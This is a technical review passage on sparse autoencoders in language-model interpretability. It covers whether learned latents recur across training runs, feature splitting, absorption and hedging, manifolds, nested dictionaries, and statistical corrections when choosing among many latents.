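Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one had no match in any of the others. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each of the other eight, only about 1% would have gone unmatched. So latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

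The most frequently active latents generally recurred in every run, and the rarest generally recurred in no other run, as we would expect if rare concepts are harder to learn. But Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that were active more often than the average shared one, so rarity can't be the only reason that runs learn different latents.

Two dictionaries with similar directions can also activate different latents on the same token. In Nelson and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-160M, matched directions from two top-k SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 active latents on a typical token matched. Allowing negative strengths raised this to about 31. A researcher who uses latents to label texts could therefore get different labels from two similar dictionaries.

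Peng and colleagues ran a harder test by training SAEs on different data. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on each of five collections of texts, using two models that represent a whole text as one vector. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in the SAE for another collection, at the same 0.7 threshold. The median for PCA was 1% and the maximum was 15%. More common latents were more likely to match, as the recovery theorem predicts. These results give some support to the idea of shared underlying directions, although the PCA figures may be low partly because PCA easily mixes directions of nearly equal variance.

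### What more data changes

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data directly. They proved that an SAE trained on a fixed random fraction of the data and one trained on all of it will converge to the same directions as the data grows, under four assumptions:

1. Both runs have the same objective for the same distribution of activations.
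2. The average loss on each sample converges to the average loss on the whole distribution.
3. Training gets close to the lowest possible loss as the sample grows.
4. All dictionaries with the lowest possible loss have the same directions, apart from their order, and are clearly separated from alternatives.

Random sampling makes the first two assumptions reasonable. The third may fail because the loss has many local minima, which Paulo and Belrose blame for the differences between training runs. The fourth requires the dictionary to be identifiable, and the differences between runs call that into question. More data alone therefore can't guarantee that different runs will learn the same latents.

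Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million token activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They used four kinds of SAE: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch) and Matryoshka BatchTopK (which also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one). They compared the SAEs trained on less data with those trained on 500 million activations.

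Reconstruction came close to its 500-million-token level early in training. One ReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents preserved 99.3% of the language model's performance at 5 million tokens and 99.5% at 500 million. Reconstruction was easy in this case because more than 1,200 latents were active on an average token. The best single latent's accuracy at detecting given concepts rose from 75.6% to 80.5%. Other scores, including the quality of automatic explanations, often rose and fell without a clear trend.

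The latents themselves changed much more, as the table shows for Gemma-2-2B. A latent has the same partner if it is paired with the same latent in the 500-million run by both encoder and decoder. A strict match also requires both similarities to be at least 0.7.

| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
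| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Having the same partner is weak evidence that two latents represent the same concept. In one example with moderate similarity, the latent from the 5-million run responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. The runs may also have started from the same random weights. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. Some of the similarity could therefore be left over from the starting weights.

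It is also unclear whether data or training time made the difference. Ghosh and colleagues say the number of optimisation steps was fixed, but they also say they used each selected activation only once. With batches of 2,048, five million activations would last about 2,400 steps and 500 million about 244,000. If the smaller runs were that short, the low match rates may partly reflect unfinished training.

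The 29% measures agreement with another SAE, so it shouldn't be read as the proportion of true concepts recovered. If two latents each have a similarity of 0.8 to the same true direction, with unrelated errors, their similarity to each other is only about 0.64, so they fail the strict test. Even two fully trained SAEs may share only 30–42% of their latents, as Paulo and Belrose found in other models. The rate at 50 million tokens could therefore already be close to the maximum possible with a different random start.

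Which activations are used matters, as well as how many. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that repeatedly selects the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens, the selected activations had norms 29% larger on average than those in the full data. The resulting SAEs had better automatic explanations in 79% of comparisons across models and settings, but reconstructed ordinary activations less well. This method might select more examples of rare concepts, but because it favours activations with large norms, it would help only if the rare concepts occur in those activations.

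### Unstable latents and stable subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 to find out what the latents that fail to recur have in common. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on the same one billion tokens in the same order. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

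The average recurrence rate was about 75%. This is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder directions. The next table shows how the results varied by SAE type at a similar L0.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
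| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In this comparison, the more stable types explained less variance. Training the top-k SAE for longer reduced the proportion of unstable latents at first, but the proportion levelled off at about 8% by ten billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues used a twentieth as much data in their largest runs, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the remaining instability.

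Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important latents in GPT-2 rarely recurred. The two teams prepared the activations differently, which may have changed the influence of PC1.

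Automatic explanations of unstable latents often described parts of words, capital letters or punctuation, while those of stable latents more often described phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different choices of axes for the same subspace. Suppose one SAE has three latents in a plane, 120 degrees apart. With non-negative strengths, two of them at most are enough to produce any point in the plane. Another SAE could use the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees. Each latent would then have a similarity of only 0.5 to the nearest latent in the other SAE, so none would match, although both sets span the same plane.

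They reproduced this effect in artificial data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the evidence for shared subspaces is less direct. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own main directions did. But the subspace is large. The effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills, was 59–65% of d for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. Some of this gap could arise because there were about five times as many stable latents, and larger sets tend to fill more dimensions. A subspace covering 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of a random direction's squared length,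 so knowing that a latent lies mostly within it tells us little about what the latent represents.

Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove every unstable latent arises this way. The best-supported cases would be small groups of latents that change from run to run while their plane or other low-dimensional subspace stays the same.

### Whether a latent is a discovered concept

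Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. On this reading, a latent is a candidate concept that needs further evidence. Failing to find a latent in one run is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. If each run has an independent 30% chance of finding the latent, five runs would find it at least once 83% of the time.

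Under Gerasimov and colleagues' interpretation, a researcher who finds a stable subspace could make a more specific claim, such as that the activations vary within a particular plane, but could not claim that one axis in that plane is the concept and another is not. If a latent recurs in almost every run, its individual direction is a better candidate for a discovery.

A direction that recurs across runs may still combine more than one concept, because every run has the same objective and usually the same data. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for both. If two concepts almost always occur together in the training texts, every SAE might likewise combine them in one latent. New texts that contain only one of the concepts could reveal the mistake, but more runs on the same texts would not.

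A latent can also match a nameable concept without recurring in another run. One of Paulo and Belrose's Pythia latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation distinguished active from inactive examples with a score of 0.865, but its similarity to the latent paired with it in the other run was only 0.10. If labelled examples confirm the explanation, the latent is a good detector of that property, even if it doesn't recur in another run.

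Such a detector still doesn't show that the language model learned the concept. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, some latents had high explanation scores, but the proportion of stable latents fell sharply. Activations in a random network still depend on the input words, so a latent can detect a pattern in the text that the network never learned to use. Comparing explanation scores with those from a random network and testing whether the latents recur can both help identify this problem.

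Gerasimov and colleagues combined several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the directions most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and performed competitively on standard tests. But unstable latents are active less often on average, so selecting for stability may discard rare concepts that appear in only a few runs.

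## What changes as a sparse dictionary grows wider or sparser

A wider dictionary can represent more concepts, but training uses the added latents for whatever lowers the loss. Some of them capture information that a smaller dictionary missed, while others split concepts that it already had.

### New concepts and finer versions of old ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information already in the smaller SAE and should replace an old latent instead. Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut they called a latent novel if its direction had a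 cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel compared with an SAE of 768 latents. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 22% higher than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher.

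The count of 657 is probably higher than the number of new concepts, because even two SAEs of the same width have many latents without a match at the 0.7 threshold. Better evidence of new concepts is that adding the novel latents usually reduced the smaller SAE's error.

The next table uses Leask and colleagues' figures for five of the widths. The last column is L0 divided by the width.

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Share of tokens on which an average latent is active |
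|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 1.4% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.36% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.09% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.04% |

Increasing the number of latents 128-fold reduced the error by 58%. The first doubling removed 18% of the error and the last only 6%. L0 hardly changed beyond 3,072 latents, so the average latent was active on fewer tokens as the dictionary grew. This could be because the new latents represent rarer concepts or pieces of common ones.

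In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues describe an early example in which one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) became three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and those that start with a lower-case l. Splits like these do little harm, because someone who finds all the narrower latents can combine them.

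Wider dictionaries can also combine separate concepts into a single latent. Suppose activations encode three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active at a time. A sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" latent over separate latents for "blue" and "square", even if colour and shape are independent.

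To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It described a latent for Albert Einstein with parts that included science, famous people and German. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This test was fairly easy because the other four options were random latents. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something specific to Einstein as well as the parts it shares with other latents.

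### Absorption

Feature splitting sometimes leads to feature absorption. A latent then appears to represent a general concept but stays off for some inputs that contain the concept, because a more specific latent already covers them.

A small example shows why this lowers the loss. Suppose 25% of inputs mention an animal and 5% mention a dog, which also counts as mentioning an animal. These are the rates in Chanin and colleagues' simulation. "Animal" and "dog" add perpendicular vectors of length 1, f₁ and f₂, to the activation. One possible dictionary has a latent for each vector. Another has the same first latent, but its second points along f₁ + f₂, scaled to length 1, so it can reconstruct a dog input by itself.

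| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents: strengths | Absorption: strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another animal | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Dog | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| No animal | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average total strength | | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average number active | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but absorption reduces the L1 penalty by 10% and the number of active latents by 17%. The encoder can switch the animal latent off for dogs by using the direction f₁ − f₂, which gives 1 for other animals and 1 − 1 = 0 for dogs. Chanin and colleagues proved that partial absorption also reduces the penalty while keeping reconstruction perfect. The penalty falls steadily as the dog latent absorbs more of the animal direction.

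In one simulation, an SAE recovered four concepts perfectly when they were independent, but showed absorption when one implied another. Absorption also occurred when the implication wasn't strict. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the strength of the general concept's latent still fell from 1 to 0.67 on inputs that had both.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs by testing latents for the first letter of a token, where the right answer is always known. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 responded to most tokens that start with S, but not to "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it was about five times as strong on that token, so it contributed a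 similar amount. Removing latent 1085 badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, and more of it in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Its measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if the general latents are completely off and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

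Dorrell derives splitting and absorption from the same condition. In an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty, no latent can be active only when another is active, unless the two have the same direction. A "labrador" latent that is active on a subset of the inputs that activate a "dog" latent would break this rule. Splitting "dog" into breeds makes the latents mutually exclusive, and so does absorption, which limits the "dog" latent to dogs other than labradors.

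The violations that Dorrell found on less familiar text were often nested latents of this kind. For example, one latent responded to French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia, it was active on much of the text, including every time a latent for words like "as" was active. Two latents that look like separate concepts in one collection of texts can therefore be nested when tested on a different collection.

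### Too few latents or the wrong L0

A dictionary that is too narrow mixes concepts in the opposite direction. In the animal example, suppose there is room for only one latent. If it points along "animal", it misses the dog component on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. If it turns by an angle θ towards "dog", the average error, ignoring the SAE's offsets, is

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ).

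The first term is the damage on other animals and the second is the remaining error on dogs. The sum is smallest at θ ≈ 13°, where it is 0.038. The best animal latent therefore includes some of the dog direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this effect feature hedging in 2025. Dorrell's conditions imply it more generally. If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", an optimal "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two are perpendicular.

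In absorption, the specific latent also encodes part of the general concept, while in hedging, the general latent also encodes part of the specific one. Adding latents reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for absorption.

Concepts can also mix when there are enough latents but too few can be active at once. Suppose two perpendicular concepts each occur alone on 10% of inputs and occur together on another 5%, and a top-k SAE has two latents but k = 1. If the latents match the concepts, the SAE loses one concept whenever both occur, for an average error of 0.05. Turning one latent 22.5° towards the other reduces the error to 0.029. The turned latent then represents a mixture, even though the dictionary has enough latents to represent each concept separately.

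Setting k = 2 removes this incentive because the correct directions now give no error, but many wrong directions also give none, such as when both latents are turned outwards by 10°. As with PC1, top-k sparsity adds no penalty for using a second latent, whereas an L1 penalty would favour the correct directions.

If the number of concepts varies from token to token, no single k would be right for all of them. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that L0 is too low in most commonly used SAEs.

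The first-letter tests also show how L0 affects individual latents. At low L0, the tokens that activated a letter's latent usually began with that letter, but the latent missed many other tokens that did too. At high L0, latents missed fewer tokens but also responded to many that began with other letters. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0–12 of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in later layers. Even at these values, no SAE latent matched a linear classifier trained with labels. The best L0 also varied between letters, so a value chosen for one concept may not suit another.

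### Concepts that fill a region

Splitting has a limit if a concept lies along a line. Dorrell shows that an SAE with an L1 penalty needs at most two latents for data on a single line, one for each direction from the SAE's offset. More generally, a wide enough dictionary can reach the lowest possible loss with one latent per ray, where a ray is a distinct direction in which the data extend from the offset. A circle has infinitely many rays, so a dictionary could keep dividing it.

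With n latents spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and only one active at a time, the average squared error is about π²/(3n²). Going from 12 latents to 24 reduces it from about 2.3% of the activation's squared length to 0.6%. Adding latents still helps under an L1 penalty when several can be active at once. Three latents can produce any point in the plane, but a point on the circle halfway between two of them needs a total strength of 2. With 12 latents, no point on the circle needs more than 1.04, so the L1 penalty is lower. In practice, the splitting stops once the remaining errors are small compared with the penalty.

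These extra latents take up places in the dictionary that could go to rarer concepts. Suppose the circle is present on 1% of tokens, and another concept of the same size occurs on one token in a million. A latent for the rare concept would reduce the average error by 0.000001. Another latent on the circle would reduce it by about 0.01 × 2π²/(3n³), which is larger until n reaches about 40. So the best dictionary would put about 40 latents around the circle before it used one for the rare concept.

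Regions with more dimensions can take up even more latents. If the error on a ten-dimensional region starts at 1 and falls as n^(−2/10), the same calculation gives about 560 latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modeled this competition for latents in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. In one regime of their model, SAEs learn far fewer concepts than they have latents, though it remains unclear whether real SAEs are in that regime.

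Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how SAEs represent such regions, which they call manifolds. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the region and is active together throughout it. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch and few are active together. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group can describe the whole region.

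One experiment trained top-k SAEs with 512 latents on artificial data that mixed 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. As k, the number of active latents, increased, the SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution. Capture was best near k = 4, so raising k beyond that made the representation less compact even though the width stayed the same.

They then trained SAEs of five kinds on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer has coordinates and an L0 of 64, 128 or 256. For concepts such as temperature, colour and the day of the week, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the variance in the concept's region the latents explained together. The explained variance kept rising after there were many more latents than the region had dimensions, which is consistent with dilution. When the concept was the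 calendar year, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, active on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

However, an SAE with a separate latent for each day of the week has not always broken up a continuous concept. Gupta and colleagues found seven separate groups at an early layer of the same model, where the output changed abruptly between days, and seven latents would suit those groups. Bhalla and colleagues instead report that the output changed smoothly as they moved activations from Wednesday to Thursday at layer 19. Whether the latents are concepts or fragments depends on whether the model represents the days separately or continuously at the layer being studied.

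If the latents are fragments, they need to be grouped to recover the whole. Similarity between decoder directions is a poor guide to which latents belong together, because two latents can cover distant parts of the same region. Bhalla and colleagues found that patterns of joint activity worked better, including cases where latents tend never to be active together. They compared the measures on only nine latents, three for each of three concepts, and acknowledge that the grouping is unreliable when latents respond to several things.

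### Latents that never fire

Some latents in a wide dictionary are never active. These dead latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss gives them no gradient. Top-k SAEs often add a second loss to revive them. As Leask and colleagues describe it, a set of dead latents, usually 512, is trained to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. The second loss is the error that still remains, and it is added to the ordinary loss with a small weight, usually 1/32.

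Training can succeed and still leave dead latents. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that formed a cross in two dimensions, and only four latents were ever active. The cross has four arms, so four latents were enough to reach the lowest possible loss. Forcing the other 26 to activate would have split the arms into pieces without adding any information.

Dead latents are hard to count when other latents are rarely active. If a concept occurs independently on one token in a million, its latent has a 37% chance of never being active in a sample of a million tokens. Removing every latent that was inactive in that sample would remove more than a third of such rare latents along with the dead ones.

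### Concepts that vary in many directions

A concept can also vary in so many ways that a sparse dictionary hardly represents it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, consider text in which a model reasons step by step. Such text often contains stock words such as "wait", but the reasoning itself can take many forms. They write the activation as

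h = a v₁ + b g,

where v₁ is the direction of the stock word and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. Here k counts directions rather than active latents. All k directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary already has a latent for each of them.

The variation along each of the k − 1 directions has a standard deviation of b/√(k − 1). Suppose a = b = 1 and a latent is active only if its strength would exceed 0.3. The latent for the stock word is then always active, but the others are active less often as k grows.

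| k | Standard deviation in each direction | Chance that a given latent is active | Chance that any of the k − 1 latents is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 18% | 84% |
| 101 | 0.10 | 0.1% | 13% |

The total variation is the same in both rows. At k = 101, most inputs activate only the latent for the stock word, although half of the activation's average squared length comes from the other directions. Ma and colleagues proved a similar result for an L1 penalty, where the fraction of g that the latents retain falls exponentially with k. For a penalty that cuts 0.3 from each strength, their bound falls from 59% of the squared length at k = 10 to 0.3% at k = 101.

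Their corresponding bound for top-k SAEs is much weaker. With 64 active latents, it rules out keeping all of the variation only when there are more than about 1,100 directions. The model also assumes the variation has no structure. If reasoning came in a few recurring types, an SAE could learn a latent for each type.

Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each, they chose the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activated each latent into ordinary text. In the 14 main combinations, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, including those with small effects. The effect was large, at least 0.8 standard deviations, for 23% to 66% of the latents.

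For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model tried to write ordinary text that activated the latent and to reword reasoning text so the latent became inactive. None of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

This is good evidence against interpreting those latents as detectors of reasoning in general. But absorption could make a latent for a real concept fail the rewording test too, because a more specific latent might activate instead when the wording changes. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't rule out many latents representing reasoning together. When they strengthened three of the candidate latents one at a time, accuracy on two sets of difficult questions stayed the same or fell, which is weak evidence either way.

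### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2025 to keep general concepts intact as the dictionary grows. Training minimizes the sum of the errors from reconstructing the activation with the first few latents alone, with a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary.

In the animal example, suppose the inner dictionary has only the first latent and the full dictionary has both. If the first latent represents "animal" and is active for dogs, the inner dictionary leaves out only the dog component, for an average error of 0.05. With absorption, the first latent is off for dogs, so the inner dictionary leaves out both components and the error is 0.10. Absorption reduces the average total strength by about 0.03 but adds 0.05 to the error, so it lowers the loss only if the penalty constant λ is above about 1.7. In an ordinary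 SAE, it lowers the loss for any λ above zero.

The inner dictionary is narrow, however, so it is prone to hedging. If we ignore the sparsity penalty and weight both sizes equally, total error is lowest when the first latent turns about 7° towards "dog". This is less than the 13° turn of a single latent alone, but the full dictionary can no longer reconstruct other animals exactly, and its error rises from zero to about 0.003, or 1% of the average squared length of the activations.

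Tests on language models show a similar tradeoff. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures covering interpretability, concept separation and practical uses. Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly worse than other types on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction but separated concepts much better, and this advantage grew with SAE size. Better reconstruction did not reliably make an SAE more useful, so choosing a width or an L0 by reconstruction alone could favour dictionaries with more absorption.

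Nesting addresses general and specific concepts, but it doesn't train an SAE to represent a curved region with a compact group of latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, including Matryoshka SAEs, and the average result was still dilution.

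## Choosing among thousands of learned features

A trained SAE's latents are a new set of features, often many times larger than the original set of activation coordinates. A researcher can use them in place of the activations, but usually has to choose a few first. A larger set of latents is more likely to contain one that matches a given concept, but also more likely to contain one that seems to match it by chance.

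### Matches by chance

Suppose a researcher has ten labelled texts and looks for a latent that is active on exactly the ones that contain the concept. Suppose also that 65,536 latents are unrelated to the concept and that each is active on a random half of all texts. Each unrelated latent has a 1/2¹⁰ chance of matching all ten labels, so about 64 of them will match perfectly. With twenty labels, the expected number is 0.06. But if the researcher accepts up to two errors among the twenty labels, about 13 unrelated latents will qualify.

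Real latents are usually sparser than this. Suppose each unrelated latent is active on only 1% of texts. If five of the ten texts contain the concept, a perfect match by chance is practically impossible, because an unrelated latent would have to be active on all five. If two texts contain it, about six latents will match by chance, and if only one does, about 600 will. The number of positive examples therefore matters much more than the total number of examples, and positive examples of a rare concept are hard to find.

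A latent that is active on few tokens may still be active on many texts. If 64 of 65,536 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on one token in 1,024. Analysts often count a latent as active on a text if it is active on any token in the text. If tokens were independent, the average latent would be active on half of all 710-token texts. The true figure is lower because a latent's active tokens tend to occur in the same texts, but the example with random halves is still more realistic than it looks.

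Latents are also correlated. If the 65,536 latents consisted of groups of ten identical copies, the expected number of chance matches would stay the same, but the matches would occur in groups of ten. With twenty labels, the probability of at least one perfect match by chance would fall from about 6% to 0.6%. If one latent did match, its nine copies would match too, but the ten together would be no better evidence than one.

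A correlation between the concept and some other property of the texts is a bigger problem. If the texts with the concept are also longer, latents that track length will match the labels, and labeling more texts with the same correlation will only make the match look more convincing.

### Correcting for the number of candidates

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false match below 5%, each latent needs a P-value below 0.05/65,536, or about 0.00000076. In the example with random halves, a perfect match on 20 labels narrowly fails, with a P-value of 1/2²⁰, or about 0.00000095, but a perfect match on 21 labels passes.

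Each doubling of the dictionary requires one more label, so a dictionary with a million latents needs 25 labels. The increase is also modest for imperfect latents. A latent that is right 70% of the time needs about 145 labels to have an even chance of passing among 65,536 candidates, and about 178 among a million. As with the variance filter, the requirement depends on the number of features only through its logarithm.

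For the same reason, discarding poor candidates in advance saves few labels. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 random latents from an SAE with 65,536 to see whether each one's strongest examples shared a meaning that no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2% passed, yet restricting the search to such latents would reduce the labels needed for a perfect match only from 21 to 18.

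The Bonferroni correction is strict because it limits the chance of even one false match. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false matches among the accepted ones. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) proposes using it to screen concept directions. The procedure sorts the P-values of the m candidates from smallest to largest, finds the largest j for which the j-th P-value is below 0.05 × j/m, and accepts the first j candidates.

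With twenty labels, a latent that makes at most one error has a P-value of at most 21/2²⁰, or 0.00002. Benjamini–Hochberg would accept such latents if there were at least 27 of them. We would expect 1.3 by chance, which is just under 5% of 27. Bonferroni would accept none of the 27.

The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg holds only if the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain ways. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, argues that the dependence between latents is too complicated to meet these conditions. He illustrates why some correction is needed with an example of 10,000 latents, of which an experiment truly affects 100. Even if testing each latent at the 5% level found all 100, it would also flag about 495 of the others, so about 83% of the discoveries would be false.

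Carlson's method controls the probability of making k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses a small k. If we set k = 5 in the example with twenty labels, we can accept every latent with at most one error, because five or more chance matches would occur only about 1% of the time if the latents were independent. For dependent latents, Carlson estimates the threshold with a bootstrap, which multiplies each text's contribution to all the test statistics by the same random number, adds up the results for each statistic and records the k-th largest. Repeating this many times shows how large the k-th largest statistic gets by chance. Using the same random number for all of a text's latents preserves the correlations between them.

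He tried this on a survey experiment about the causes of inflation. Some respondents read an explanation based on pent-up demand after the COVID-19 pandemic, and the next day all respondents explained inflation in their own words. The data had 758 responses and 5,420 latents from an SAE for a Gemma model. Bonferroni gave 97 discoveries, the bootstrap with k = 1 gave 106, and the bootstrap with k = 5 gave 162. One latent for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" increased by nearly as much as the category the original researchers had coded by hand.

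In a second experiment with 673 responses, k = 1 gave three discoveries, none of them informative. One was the word "a" or "an" before "result". Setting k = 5 gave 17 discoveries, of which at least 13 should be genuine, barring the 5% chance of error.

Once a latent shows a genuine difference, the concept it represents still has to be named. Carlson had a language model describe each latent from its strongest examples, then had another model use the description to predict which held-out responses activated the latent. He called a description good if its accuracy was above 75%, which is a weak standard for sparse latents. If a latent is active on 10% of responses, a description that never applies would be 90% accurate. He also defined versions based on precision and recall, which would expose this failure, but he reported accuracy.

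### Probes on latents and on raw activations

When the concept is known and labels exist, one can train a probe on the whole activation instead of choosing latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a sentence is grammatical.

Restricting a probe to a few features is an older idea. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on small numbers of neurons, and when they limited a probe to one neuron, they found individual neurons that responded to a single concept. Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to work better than neurons because each latent is meant to represent one concept. A probe on a few suitable latents has few weights to learn, which should help most when labels are few or unreliable.

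The experiments used the last token's activation from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with public SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples. The competing probes used the raw activations and included logistic regression, PCA followed by regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

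Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task by its ROC AUC on validation data, then measured that method on test data. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would have favoured whichever type had more versions to try. They ran the procedure once with only the ordinary probes and once with the SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

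Harder conditions didn't change the outcome. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any tested setting, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples and proportions of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation labels would then be wrong too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

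With very few examples, the researchers often did choose SAE probes by validation score, but this was because several methods had perfect scores and they had decided to break ties in favour of SAEs. Perfect scores on so few examples are as uninformative here as in the search through random latents.

SAE width hardly mattered, although the largest dictionary offered more than 60 times as many candidates as the smallest. This is roughly what we would expect with a thousand labels if the effect of adding candidates grows only logarithmically. Choosing more latents helped, and so did a higher L0, which would make sense if many of the tasks depended on information spread over several latents.

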